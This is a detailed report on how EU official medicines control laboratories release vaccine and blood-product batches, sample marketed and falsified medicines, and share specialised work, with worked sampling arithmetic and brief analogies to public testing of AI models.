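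Some laboratories objected that their national accreditation bodies already examined their quality systems and that the whole network had agreed to treat the two routes as equal. The secretariat promised to pass their concerns to WHO. The network met again in Belgrade in May 2026, according to PIWet-PIB's *31st OMCL Annual Meeting in Belgrade, Serbia* (2026), an account by a Polish veterinary laboratory. There is no known public decision on the proposal.

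The extra work would be considerable but probably manageable. Auditing the 17 laboratories once would take about as many audits as the network carried out in 2023. If the laboratories then joined the four-year cycle, they would add four or five audits a year. Most of the auditors would have to come from other OMCLs, which would lose those staff for several days per audit, plus time for preparation and follow-up.

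It is less clear whether the audits would make anyone's results more reliable. The objectors are right that a second audit against ISO/IEC 17025 would repeat much of the first. WHO also has a point, because an outsider cannot tell from an accreditation certificate whether the assessor checked the network's own requirements. Comparing the proficiency results of the 17 laboratories with those of attested laboratories would provide better evidence than either argument, but the published totals do not separate the two groups.

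## Batch release of vaccines and blood products

Public laboratories test only a small share of most medicines, but most EU countries require them to check every batch of a vaccine before the company can sell it. EU law lets countries require the same for medicines made from human blood or plasma. This procedure is called Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR). Biological products are checked this way because their batches can vary more than those of simple chemicals. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* attributes this concern to their greater molecular complexity.

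In this field, the official laboratories do keep pace with the manufacturers batch for batch, although they run far fewer tests on each one.

### What Article 114 allows and forbids

Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, is the legal basis for both the official check of a batch and the duty to recognise another member state's check. Under EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024), if a batch arrives in Portugal with a German certificate, the Portuguese authority cannot test it again before sale, or even ask for the manufacturer's records on it. It can still test samples taken from the market later.

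A manufacturer should therefore submit each batch to only one laboratory. This saves work and vaccine doses and reduces false alarms. Milne, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*, point out that a good batch can fail a complex biological test because of a technical error. Suppose each laboratory wrongly fails 1% of good batches. If ten countries each tested the same good batch, the chance of at least one rejection would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. The disadvantage of using one laboratory is that if it wrongly passes a bad batch, that batch can enter every national market, which makes the audits and proficiency tests especially important.

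The duty applies in the EU and the European Economic Area. Switzerland has joined by agreement for vaccines and blood products, and Israel for vaccines. Britain, Canada and Australia exchange information with the network, but under those arrangements no party has to accept another's certificates.

In April 2023 the European Commission proposed pharmaceutical legislation to replace the 2001 directive, but the existing rules, including Article 114, apply until the replacement takes effect. The network could probably cope with a new deadline or different paperwork, but it depends much more on keeping member states' duty to accept each other's certificates. Without that duty, a manufacturer could face separate tests in each country.

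### One batch, from the choice of laboratory to the certificate

A company developing an mRNA vaccine has to find an official laboratory early. EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)* recommends contacting one at least a year before applying for a licence, and preparing a second laboratory as well. The company can choose any laboratory in the batch release network that has the competence and capacity, passes external audits and agrees to do the work.

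Next, the company transfers its test methods to the laboratory, which must show that it can run them. This normally takes 12 to 18 months. Sciensano, the Belgian public health institute that runs one of the laboratories, allows up to two years for complex vaccines. The EMA usually needs at least a year to assess the application, so the laboratory can be ready by the time the company gets its licence.

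The laboratory does not repeat all of the company's tests. Experts from several OMCLs write a guideline for each type of vaccine, selecting the most useful tests from those in the licence, and the whole network approves it. For COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, they chose four:

- **Appearance:** whether the liquid looks as it should.
- **Identity:** whether the vial contains the right active substance.
- **Potency:** whether the vaccine is strong enough.
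- **Integrity:** whether the mRNA is still in one piece.

The manufacturer's own list is much longer, according to *Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen* (Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues, 2022).

Potency is the least straightforward of the four. Laboratories can take physical and chemical measurements, such as the amount of mRNA and how much of it is inside its protective fat particles, but these do not directly show that cells can make the protein. In Oslo in 2025, the Austrian OMCL presented a test that shows this directly. Analysts add a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to living cells and measure the protein the cells have produced after 24 hours. 鄧 and 侯 report that the first six batches met the specification, but the laboratory had not finished validating the test, and the network did not require it.

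When the company has filled the vials, it sends some of them to the laboratory. Later it sends a protocol, which here means a record of how it made and tested that batch. The laboratory checks the protocol and its own results against the licence. If everything complies, it issues a certificate.

The company sends a copy of the certificate to each country where it wants to sell the batch, with a form giving details such as the number of containers. It can start selling there if the authority raises no objection within seven working days. Germany also requires a national release notice.

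If the batch fails, nobody may sell it. The laboratory notifies the company and sends a confidential notice to the other laboratories in the batch release network, the national authorities, the EMA, the European Commission and EDQM. Other member states can ask for the technical details. If a problem emerges after the laboratory has issued the certificate, it cannot recall the certificate. But if the batch has to be withdrawn from the market, the laboratory can declare the certificate void so that nobody uses it to distribute more of the batch.

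### Extra tests and plasma pools

Phase 1 is the procedure's normal set of tests. A laboratory, authority or inspectorate can also ask for phase 2, a temporary set of additional tests. Possible reasons include a new factory, reports of side effects, unexpectedly variable results or a critical inspection report. Whoever asks for phase 2 must tell the other laboratories why. To keep the extra tests permanently, the network must revise the guideline.

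The Austrian laboratory suggested considering phase 2 when an mRNA vaccine is new or targets a new virus strain, because the changed RNA sequence might make the resulting protein less stable. The company's general method may still work, but good results with the old strain are weaker evidence for the new one.

The network also has to update its guidelines for planned product changes. GSK intended to launch a ready-mixed liquid version of its shingles vaccine Shingrix in early 2026. In May 2025, the network added a purity test for the finished product and kept an existing phase 2 test on the bulk material, so that the guideline covered both versions.

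Medicines made from blood plasma need another check because manufacturers mix plasma from many donors, and one infected donation can contaminate a whole pool. An Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) tests samples from every pool for signs of viruses such as HIV and hepatitis B and C. The certificate for the final medicine must confirm that an OMCL has tested all the pools used to make it.

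### Why the certificate comes within days

The laboratory has 60 days by law, counted from when it has the samples, the protocol and any fee. According to Milne and colleagues, it normally issues the certificate within one to seven working days of receiving the protocol. This is possible because the manufacturer sends samples as soon as it begins its own quality control, so the two can test in parallel.

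Suppose the manufacturer needs 20 working days to test a batch and complete the protocol, and the official laboratory needs 15 days for its tests and 2 to review the protocol. If the laboratory waited for the protocol before starting its tests, the certificate would be ready on day 37. With parallel testing it is ready on day 22, so the official check adds only the two days of review. But if the laboratory's tests took 30 days, the batch would have to wait for them even with parallel testing.

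The one-to-seven-day figure therefore measures the extra wait, while the testing itself can take much longer. The wait grows if the laboratory has to repeat a test or the manufacturer did not send samples early.

Slow tests limit how much parallel testing can speed up release. Animal tests often take around 60 days, while the laboratory methods that can replace them take from a few hours to a week. The network chose only animal-free tests for COVID-19 vaccines, which was one reason it could release them quickly.

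Parallel testing wastes some work, since a batch may pass the official tests and then fail the manufacturer's. It also requires the manufacturer to submit a batch before knowing whether it is good enough. Public testers who wanted to finish by a model's planned release date would similarly have to ask the AI developer for the model before the developer had completed its own evaluations. If they received it later, they would have to delay the release or rush.

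### How many batches the laboratories handle

Keitel reports in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that laboratories in 12 member states tested more than 4,000 vaccine batches in 2018. In 2021, 11 laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine and about 3,600 batches of other vaccines. The pandemic thus added roughly 44% to their other vaccine work. They released over 1,700 COVID-19 batches in 2022 and about 320 in 2023.

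These figures leave out blood products. EDQM reports that, with those included, the laboratories evaluated around 11,900 final batches in 2023 and screened about 12,460 plasma pools. The work is spread unevenly, but even a small laboratory can contribute a lot. Norway's laboratory has 22 staff, who also test other kinds of medicines. In 2024 it tested 174 vaccine batches from five manufacturers, and it also cleared 188 vaccine batches and 343 batches of blood products for the Norwegian market.

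Many countries outside the network also use the certificates. More than half of the COVID-19 vaccine batches released by EU laboratories went to over 160 countries outside the European Economic Area. The certificates allowed some importing countries to skip their own tests, although each was free to decide whether an EU certificate was enough.

### Preparing for the COVID-19 vaccines

EDQM began organising the laboratories for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020, before anyone knew which candidates would work. In July it sent manufacturers a list of which laboratories could run which tests, and advice on transferring methods early.

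The October 2020 edition of EDQM's *Overview of OMCL testing capabilities with reference to potential COVID-19 vaccines* covered 12 laboratories. Eleven could potentially test mRNA vaccines, but only five could potentially test DNA vaccines. One biosensor technique was available only in Austria and Italy. Some vaccines contained genetically modified material, which laboratories needed legal permission to handle. Poland's laboratory could get this immediately, while Italy's expected to wait two months. EDQM advised companies that chose the British laboratory to add one in an EU country, in case recognition of British certificates ended because of Brexit.

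The laboratories cut the usual 12 to 18 months of preparation to a few months, and in one case to four weeks, by adopting methods before the manufacturers had fully validated them. As a result, they had to make more late adjustments, and some specifications changed only hours before authorisation. Some manufacturers were very reluctant to share information about their products. Laboratories also had to buy equipment for vaccines that might never reach the market, and their governments had to accept that risk.

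EDQM announced its first three testing guidelines for COVID-19 vaccines on 12 November 2020, before the EU had authorised any such vaccine, according to PharmTech's *EDQM Publishes Guidelines on Batch Release for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). The first batch release certificate, for BioNTech and Pfizer's Comirnaty, followed on 22 December, one day after the vaccine was authorised. Sediri-Schön and colleagues at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which released the first batches, give the date as 23 December.

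Milne and colleagues list these dates for the first six vaccines:

| Vaccine | EU authorisation | First protocol received | First certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comirnaty | 21 Dec 2020 | 21 Dec 2020 | 22 Dec 2020 |
| Spikevax (Moderna) | 6 Jan 2021 | 6 Jan 2021 | 6 Jan 2021 |
| Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | 29 Jan 2021 | 1 Feb 2021 | 1 Feb 2021 |
| Jcovden (Janssen) | 11 Mar 2021 | 8 Apr 2021 | 9 Apr 2021 |
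| Nuvaxovid (Novavax) | 20 Dec 2021 | 20 Feb 2022 | 21 Feb 2022 |
| Valneva | 24 Jun 2022 | 12 Aug 2022 | 16 Aug 2022 |

The longest interval between protocol and certificate was four days. When a vaccine's first certificate came weeks after authorisation, nearly all of that time passed before the manufacturer sent the protocol.

Milne and colleagues work for EDQM and the laboratories, so they were judging their own work when they claimed that official testing caused no delay. The dates support the claim for the first batch of each vaccine, but those are only six batches, and the laboratories had checked more than 2,750 by the end of July 2022.

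The speed also depended on resources that laboratories do not always have. Staff worked seven days a week, some laboratories hired more people, and laboratories postponed less essential work. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut introduced shifts, partly so that one infected employee would not send the whole team into quarantine. Milne and colleagues report that the release of other vaccines and blood products continued as usual. They do not recommend using all the emergency measures in normal times, and they would prefer manufacturers to finish validating their methods before transferring them.

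### Is the second test worth doing?

An official laboratory can find a bad batch that the manufacturer has measured incorrectly, even though the manufacturer has already done all of these tests. But if both use the same method, the laboratory will also miss any defect that the method cannot detect, as the heparin case showed.

This seems to have happened with one of the early COVID-19 vaccine batches. An OMCL found that potency varied between vials and was below the limit in some. After an investigation with the manufacturer, part of the batch could not be used, and the manufacturer improved its analytical procedure. That improvement suggests that the original procedure did not detect the variation well enough.

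Keitel, writing as EDQM's director, adds that checking every batch lets laboratories notice trends and act before a product falls outside its limits. Each laboratory's annual report should include graphs comparing its results with the manufacturer's. If the two gradually diverge, the laboratory's or the manufacturer's measurements are changing, even though every batch still passes. Staff also get practical experience with products from competing manufacturers, which no single company has. These are good reasons for an official laboratory to do some testing itself, but they do not prove that it must test every batch.

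In the United States, by contrast, the FDA inspects manufacturers' facilities, reviews their test results for vaccine batches and has the right to run its own tests, according to *Harnessing the power of novel animal-free test methods*. Comparing how many defective batches reach patients under each system would be the best evidence of what routine European testing adds.

It is also hard to tell how many batches fail. Milne and colleagues say that the laboratories rejected "a small number" of COVID-19 batches, and Sciensano calls a certificate of non-compliance "a rare event", but neither gives a rate. Laboratories list rejected and withdrawn batches, and the reasons, in their annual reports, but only the network and its official partners can read them.

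Even a published rejection rate could understate how often official testing finds problems. If a batch fails during parallel testing and the manufacturer withdraws it before the procedure ends, the network may not formally count it as non-compliant. The laboratory still informs the others, so that the manufacturer cannot simply submit the batch to another laboratory. Suppose laboratories formally reject 5 of 5,000 batches and manufacturers withdraw another 15 after failed official tests. The rejection rate would be 0.1%, but official testing would have found problems in 0.4% of batches.

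The tests would still be useful if the rate were low, because a single batch can contain millions of doses and manufacturers may work more carefully when they know that somebody will check. But the public cannot judge whether the benefit justifies the cost without knowing how many bad batches the laboratories stop. The network should publish yearly totals, which it could do without naming products or companies.

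The manufacturer's freedom to choose its laboratory is a more serious concern. Some laboratories also charge fees. The 60 days start only after the laboratory has received any fee due, so payment for a batch should not depend on whether it passes. But a manufacturer might send future batches elsewhere if one fails, so a laboratory that relies on fees has a reason not to displease a large customer.

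Several rules limit this risk. All laboratories must run the tests in the same guideline, and external auditors check how they work. Laboratories must also enter their results in a shared database, normally within a week. Another country can test the product once it is on sale. Changing laboratories is slow because the new one has to learn the methods. However, EDQM's sensible advice to prepare two laboratories makes it easier for a manufacturer to move its batches to the more lenient one.

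These safeguards probably make it difficult for a laboratory to ignore clearly bad results. They work less well for borderline decisions, such as whether to repeat a test or accept an explanation in the protocol. The network could look for leniency in these decisions by comparing how often different laboratories reject or question similar products. It could also assign some batches itself, which would give it a comparison that does not depend on which laboratories manufacturers choose.

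## Testing medicines taken from the market, authorised and falsified

Official checks before sale mostly cover vaccines and blood products. For other medicines, the first official test, if there is one, usually happens when patients are already taking them. Testing this late makes it harder for the company to pick out a good sample, because an inspector can take packs from a wholesaler. It may also reveal damage from storage or transport that no test at the factory could detect.

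### Medicines with one licence for the whole EU

The EMA and EDQM run a yearly testing programme for centrally authorised medicines, which have a single licence for the whole EU. EMA staff and scientific committees draw up a list of products, giving priority to those with a higher risk of quality problems, and an advisory group from the laboratories comments on it. National inspectors take packs from the supply chain in their own countries. EDQM coordinates the testing and sends the samples to OMCLs that have the right methods. The laboratories report to EDQM, and the EMA follows up any problems with the company.

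A country can sample products without testing them itself. In 2025 the Danish Medicines Agency took packs of five centrally authorised medicines from wholesalers, checked their labels and found no faults. Its biological laboratory took part in two studies from that year's programme and finished two from the year before, measuring, among other things, how strongly medicines acted on living cells.

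The programme grew from nine products in its 1997-1998 pilot to 58 in 2017, with more than 700 in total, according to the microbiologist Tim Sandle's summary of a review by the EMA and EDQM. The main list for 2023 was shorter, with 38 human medicines, six veterinary medicines and one active substance. But EDQM also ran separate projects that year on generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and imported packs, so the shorter list does not necessarily mean less testing.

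Most of the problems that laboratories found in the first 20 years led the EMA to make companies change their approved test methods. Only a few samples failed to meet the specification, and these led to retesting, inspections, recalls or a halt in supply. An official laboratory is well placed to notice a badly described method because its analysts work only from the approved text, while the company's analysts may have got used to doing something slightly different.

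The Danish laboratory found such a case in 2025 during its national work. The agency was having difficulties with a company that had bought many products from other firms, so the laboratory tested two of those products. Both passed every test, but the test methods had changed when they were transferred to a new laboratory, and the agency had never approved the changes.

The results for 2023 look similar to the earlier ones. By the end of that year, laboratories had found only one out-of-specification result among the centrally authorised products, along with a few technical or regulatory problems. For later years, EMA's *Key figures in 2025* does not give the programme's test results, but it does count confirmed quality defects in these medicines, whoever found them:

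| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quality defects | 188 | 221 | 167 |
| Recalls | 9 | 9 | 11 |

In 2025 the EMA received 553 reports of suspected defects, the most in recent years. None of the confirmed defects required a Class 1 recall, which is used for defects that could threaten life or seriously damage health.

Manufacturers have to report defects, so the companies' own checks probably found many of the 188 recorded in 2023. That total includes problems such as wrong labels and damaged containers, so it is not directly comparable with the programme's single out-of-specification result. Still, the gap is so wide that official testing almost certainly finds only a small share of the known problems. The programme probably does more good by checking whether approved methods work outside the company's own laboratory than by finding defects.

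It also covers parallel distribution, in which an independent trader buys a medicine in one EU country and sells it in another, often after repackaging it. The EMA received 2,926 initial notifications of such trade in 2025. Denmark sampled eight of these products that year and found that on two of them, both from one distributor, the tamper-evident seal could be removed without leaving a visible trace. A chemical test would have missed this because there was nothing wrong with the medicine itself.

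### Medicines licensed by national agencies

About 90% of the medicines that enter the EU market have national licences, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). Most are generics, and companies usually get licences for them in several countries at once, with one agency leading the assessment. The OMCLs test these products under a parallel scheme.

In 2023, the scheme's 19th year, 28 laboratories completed roughly 1,300 projects, 15% of them on veterinary medicines. About 44 projects (3.4%) had at least one result out of specification, and 0.5% revealed regulatory problems.

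The laboratories use a shared database to plan their sampling and report their results, so that two of them do not test the same product by accident. By the end of 2023 it held more than 17,800 records from 37 OMCLs, as well as about 2,200 risk assessments that recommend particular tests. Assessors make these recommendations before a medicine is licensed, when they know its weak points well. As with the batch release reports, only the laboratories and health authorities can see the database.

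Denmark sent six products to other OMCLs under this scheme in 2025. For each such sample, it asks for an extra pack so that its own staff can check the label while another laboratory tests the contents. This division of work is sensible because the label is in Danish, while the tablets are the same in every country.

Other studies look at one substance across many countries. In 2025 EDQM coordinated a study of how quickly tablets of alendronic acid, an osteoporosis drug, break up in liquid. All six products on the Danish market met their specifications, but only four of the specifications set a minimum time, between 30 seconds and one minute. A minimum makes sense because alendronic acid can injure the gullet if a tablet breaks up before it reaches the stomach. A laboratory that tested only one of the other two products could pass it without noticing that competing products had an extra safeguard.

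### What a small sample can reveal

Whether 1,300 projects a year is enough depends on what the laboratories hope to find. Suppose that a share p of the units on the market is defective and a laboratory tests n units, which it has picked independently and at random. Each unit has a chance of 1 − p of being good, so the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defective unit is therefore:

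**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If one tablet in ten is too weak, a laboratory that tests 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one weak tablet. If only one in a thousand is too weak, the chance is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰).

| Share of defective units | 20 tested | 100 tested | 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

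To have a 95% chance of finding a defect, a laboratory would need to test 29 tablets if one in ten is defective, and 2,995 if one in 1,000 is. A clean result from a small sample therefore proves little. If 20 tablets all pass, the defect rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Independence between samples matters as much as the number of tests, because many manufacturing faults affect a whole batch. Suppose one batch in 50 is bad throughout. A laboratory that tests 20 tablets from a single batch has a 2% chance of finding the problem, since the other 19 tablets give the same result as the first. If it tests one tablet from each of 20 batches instead, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

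Pooling makes laboratories more likely to come across rare defects. If one product in a thousand had a serious defect, a laboratory that tested 50 randomly chosen products a year would have about a 5% chance of testing a defective one. A network that tested 1,300 would have about a 73% chance, and it could warn every member. Small laboratories gain a lot from this, provided that they test different products and share their results.

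The formula also holds only if the laboratory recognises a defective unit when it tests one. If the method cannot detect the defect, P is zero however many units the laboratory tests, as happened with the contaminated heparin.

The same arithmetic applies when public AI testers run a model through a task many times. If the model does something dangerous in one run in a thousand, 20 independent runs will nearly always miss it. The developer can usually do far more runs, so public testers will find it hardest to match the developer's testing on rare behaviours if they rely on the number of runs alone.

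### Why the failure rate does not describe the market

OMCLs choose many of their samples because they expect to find problems. This pushes up the 3.4% figure, so it should not be read as the share of all nationally licensed medicines that are defective.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 100 are high-risk, and 10% of these are defective. Of the other 900, 1% are defective. That makes 10 + 9 = 19 defective products, or 1.9% of the market. If a laboratory can test 100 products, it makes sense to pick 80 from the high-risk group and 20 from the rest. On average it finds 8 + 0.2 = 8.2 defective products, a failure rate of 8.2%. This is more than four times the true rate, although the laboratory has made no mistakes. A random sample of 100 would give about the right rate, but it would find only about two defective products instead of eight.

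The results can also understate defects. If the people who rate the risks overlook a type of product, few of its defects will appear in the results. And when a laboratory changes how it rates risk, as the Danish laboratory did in 2025, the share of samples that fail can change even if the medicines have not.

Researchers who want to know about the whole market need a representative sample. *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* sampled medicines at random in Indonesia and weighted the results by sales volume, so that widely sold medicines counted for more. Such a survey needs many samples, and the researchers could not afford to test theirs for impurities.

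For a network whose main job is to find bad medicines, risk-based sampling is the better use of most of its budget. OMCLs also pick some products at random. If EDQM published the results from these random samples separately, outsiders could begin to judge whether the quality of medicines was getting better or worse.

### Medicines with no specification

A laboratory testing an authorised medicine knows what the product should contain and can call the manufacturer if a method does not work. It has neither advantage with illegal products. These include falsified medicines, which the World Health Organization defines as those that deliberately misrepresent their identity, composition or source. A genuine product that fails to meet its specification is called "substandard".

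Falsified medicines sometimes reach ordinary pharmacies. *Transnational Criminal Enterprise* describes how criminals brought more than 72,000 packs of three expensive medicines, for cancer, heart disease and psychosis, into the United Kingdom between November 2006 and May 2007. Pharmacies dispensed an estimated 32,000 of the packs. Tests showed that the cancer and heart medicines contained 70% to 80% of the required active ingredient, so an ordinary measurement of content would have exposed them. But the discovery came partly by luck, when an employee of a repackaging company noticed that the batch numbers on some blister packs were back to front.

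Other falsified products pass the ordinary tests. *Detecting falsified oral contraceptives by visual assessment and diffuse reflectance spectroscopy* describes a contraceptive pill sold under another product's brand name. It contained the right amount of hormone and dissolved properly. The researchers identified it as fake by its appearance and by how it reflected different wavelengths of light. In the Indonesian survey, most of the confirmed falsified samples also passed the quality tests. Their expiry dates did not match the genuine batch numbers, so the researchers suspect that someone had put later dates on old but genuine medicines.

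Examination should therefore start with the packaging. In the EU, each pack of most prescription medicines carries a square code with a unique number, which a pharmacist can check against a central database. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics Seized in Belgium* (2026) covers antibiotics that the Belgian authorities had intercepted, some of them in the post. None of the packs had the code, and the paper concludes that they probably came from outside the legal supply chain. The check takes seconds and needs no chemistry, but it only works on packs that reach a pharmacy or an inspector.

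### Identifying an unknown substance

To analyse the contents, most OMCLs combine chromatography with mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of molecules. The laboratory screens for a long list of substances at once. It then confirms any match, ideally against a reference standard, and measures the amount if that affects the health risk or the legal case.

In the Danish screen for semaglutide and similar drugs, a match requires at least three signals from the instrument, with a mass error below 10 parts per million, or 0.01 units on a reading of 1,000. A large molecule gives several signals because it can pick up different numbers of electric charges, and the instrument measures mass divided by charge. Each charge also adds about one unit of mass, so a molecule with a mass of 4,000 gives a signal near 1,001 when it carries four charges and near 801 when it carries five. If the laboratory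 has a reference standard, the sample must also take as long as the standard to pass through the column. If it has none, it reports the identification only as the most likely one.

A targeted screen like this can find only substances on its list. To practise identifying unknown substances, the network regularly sends its members a "blind" sample and lets them choose their own methods. This exercise is closer to everyday work on illegal products than a proficiency test with a prescribed method. Letting laboratories choose their methods also makes it less likely that they will all make the same mistake. Twenty-nine OMCLs took part in the 2023 round, but unfortunately EDQM's annual report does not give the share that identified the substance correctly.

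### What laboratories find on the illegal market

The network also collects results on particular kinds of illegal product. For a study it finished in 2023, 14 OMCLs contributed more than 300 results on drugs used to improve sports performance. They most often reported ibutamoren (which makes the body release growth hormone), ostarine (which imitates some effects of anabolic steroids) and cardarine (which changes how the body uses fat).

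Between January 2020 and August 2024, the Polish OMCL tested 601 samples of performance-enhancing drugs that police and prosecutors had seized. *Illegal and falsified medicines self-administrated in not approved post-cycle therapy* (Blazewicz, Poplawska and colleagues, 2025) analyses products that bodybuilders take after a course of steroids to restore their hormones. Denmark's laboratory tested only six suspected illegal products in 2025 and found undeclared active ingredients in four. The number it receives has fallen considerably in recent years. A laboratory that tests so few samples will rarely be the first to see a new drug, so it depends on colleagues elsewhere to hear about it.

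The network's next study covered nootropics, products that people take to improve concentration, memory or sleep. Vanhee, Deconinck and colleagues (2025), in *The Occurrence of Illicit Smart Drugs or Nootropics in Europe and Australia*, collected results from about a dozen OMCLs for January 2020 to September 2024. The laboratories reported 159 samples containing 34 substances. Melatonin, the stimulant modafinil and the Parkinson's drug levodopa made up more than half of the findings. Some samples contained research chemicals tested only in cells or animals. About half of the products looked like dietary supplements, so many buyers probably did not know they were taking a drug.

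Even a correct identification does not always settle whether a product is illegal, because legality can depend on the dose and the country. A food supplement may provide up to 0.3 milligrams of melatonin a day in Belgium, 1 milligram in Italy and 2 milligrams in France, so the laboratories had to measure the amount in a melatonin product before they could include it in the study. One supplement contained 20.3 milligrams per capsule or tablet, about twice the recommended daily maximum.

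These results are even less representative of the market as a whole than those for authorised medicines. Customs and law enforcement agencies supplied more than 74% of the nootropic samples, and in many countries they also send seized products to laboratories outside the network. Vanhee and colleagues also left out products that claimed to contain a nootropic but did not. Without the number of products that laboratories tested and found harmless, nobody can calculate a failure rate. The study is good evidence of which substances are in circulation but gives hardly any idea of how many people take them.

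The quantities are far too large for laboratories to test every item. Ireland's medicines regulator alone detained 1,000,984 tablets and other units of falsified and illegal medicines in 2024, according to the *HPRA annual report 2024*. The network therefore works with customs laboratories, which encounter many of these products first, and each side invites the other to join its studies.

### Chemical fingerprints

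A laboratory may identify the drug in a tablet without knowing who made it. Two factories can produce the same active ingredient by different routes, leaving different traces of solvents and by-products that together form a fingerprint. For instance, one manufacturer's product might always contain a little acetone, while another's contains ethanol and a particular impurity. Both products can be well within the legal limits.

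To use fingerprints, the network first has to collect genuine material from known manufacturers. *GEONs API fingerprint project*, by Courselle, Raimondo and colleagues, describes how it did this for sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra. The network later did the same for tadalafil, a similar drug, and Deconinck and colleagues (2023) used 46 samples in *Clustering of Tadalafil API Samples According to their Manufacturer*. The laboratories ran the usual pharmacopoeia tests on these samples and then measured their fingerprints.

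The researchers used statistical software to group samples with similar profiles. They could characterise every manufacturer in the study using data on impurities, leftover solvents and NMR signals. If a suspicious sample is labelled as containing tadalafil from one of these manufacturers, a laboratory can start with the test that best distinguishes that manufacturer. If the sample matches none of the known manufacturers, the laboratory has to investigate further.

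A mismatch does not prove that a product is fake. The ingredient may come from a legitimate factory that was not in the study, or the manufacturer may have changed its process since. The collection therefore needs regular updates, which depend on companies' cooperation. Most makers of genuine medicines have good reason to help, since fakes damage their sales and reputation. In 2025, Denmark obtained 23 samples of the active ingredient of the cancer drug lenalidomide from companies that sell the drug there, tested them and sent them to EDQM for a fingerprint study planned for 2026.

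Fingerprinting works best when a counterfeiter has bought the active ingredient from someone other than the genuine manufacturer. It would not expose the Indonesian packs if they were old medicines with new dates, because the genuine manufacturer would have made the tablets. To detect those, an inspector has to compare the batch number and expiry date with the company's records.

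## Dividing specialisms among laboratories of unequal size

Pooling lets a small country leave some kinds of test to others, as long as someone in the network still does them. In 2025 that stopped being true for radioactive medicines, when Denmark closed the only team in the network that tested them.

### How laboratories share out the work

Laboratories mostly choose their own work. They can decline a manufacturer's request for batch release, and they use the shared database to avoid products that other laboratories have already tested.

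Competency lists help match products with laboratories. EDQM updated its list of COVID-19 testing skills twice in 2021, as vaccines and laboratories changed. A manufacturer can use such a list to find laboratories that know a technique, but those laboratories may not have time to do the testing. The network therefore had a contingency plan in case one laboratory could no longer release batches. According to Milne and colleagues, it never had to use the plan.

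Other shared work depends on laboratories volunteering. EDQM asks them to lead studies of new methods and reference standards, suggest methods and donate materials. A standard used across Europe may depend on results from very few laboratories. In 2024, EDQM assigned the content of a new standard for filgrastim, a drug that stimulates white blood cells, using results from three laboratories. One of these was Denmark's, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025).

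Laboratories also test products for one another and share methods directly. Denmark sent 11 products to another OMCL in 2024, and it tested some radioactive medicines at another OMCL's request. When the Swiss laboratory replaced its unreliable protein test, it started from a method the Italian laboratory had published in 2023. Even a narrow specialism can be useful to everyone. At the network's 2026 meeting, PIWet-PIB, the Polish veterinary laboratory, presented an update on how well two oral rabies vaccines withstand heat.

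### A large laboratory and a small one

Eleven laboratories handled about 5,200 vaccine batches in 2021, divided according to their capacity and expertise rather than equally. An equal split would have given each about 470 batches, or about 330 without the COVID-19 vaccines. Norway's laboratory tested 174 vaccine batches in 2024, roughly half of that 330. Milne and colleagues chart the 2021 number for each laboratory but identify the laboratories only by letter. This may spare small laboratories some embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how much of Europe's vaccine supply depends on one or two large ones.

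Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut is one of the large laboratories. 鄧 and 侯 describe how it used its results from about 480 batches released in 2024 to improve the test for prekallikrein activator in albumin. No batch had more than 2.1 units per millilitre, and the legal limit is 35. The institute could therefore stop preparing the highest concentrations of the reference standard, which was in short supply, and use only a half to a third as much of it. It still runs the full test if a batch gives a positive result.

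A small laboratory would have struggled to justify this change with its own data. As with the tablets, 20 clean results would leave a lot of doubt, while 480 randomly chosen batches with low levels suggest that fewer than 0.7% have higher levels. The other laboratories can rely on the German laboratory's results to adopt the shorter test, without collecting hundreds of their own.

Norway's 22 staff test vaccines against tuberculosis, meningitis, rotavirus and several other diseases, and some of these tests still require mice or guinea pigs. Other countries can use the resulting certificates, and in return Norway gets access to batches tested elsewhere. In 2024 it cleared 531 batches of vaccines and blood products for its own market. If other laboratories had tested all of them, Norway would have received about three tested batches for every one it tested. The real ratio is probably lower,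 because Norway may have tested some of the 531 itself.

Norway could perhaps get the same certificates without its own laboratory. But the laboratory's staff also test the country's emergency stocks of medicines and examine suspected fakes, and it helps that the people doing this work answer to the national authority.

Shorter deadlines could make the uneven load harder to manage. 鄧 and 侯 report that the draft EU pharmaceutical law discussed at a meeting in May 2025 would give laboratories 30 days for batch release instead of 60, although laboratories could extend this to 60 without giving a reason. One expert at the meeting objected that the procedure already often takes more than 60 days. The usual wait of about a week is consistent with this because it is counted only from the arrival of the manufacturer's protocol.

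### The closure of the Danish radiopharmaceutical team

Radiopharmaceuticals are medicines that contain radioactive atoms. They are used in about 10 million procedures a year in the EU, 90% of them for diagnosis, according to EMA's *Radiopharmaceuticals* (2026). In a typical scan, the hospital takes radioactive technetium from a device called a generator and mixes it with a kit containing a molecule that carries the technetium to the part of the body being scanned.

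The Danish laboratory tested the generators and the kits. It measured how much of the radioactivity was in the intended chemical form and how much came from the intended isotope. Technetium that does not attach to the carrier molecule can collect in the wrong organ and spoil the scan. The laboratory also checked whether hospitals had received the mixing instructions that the company used.

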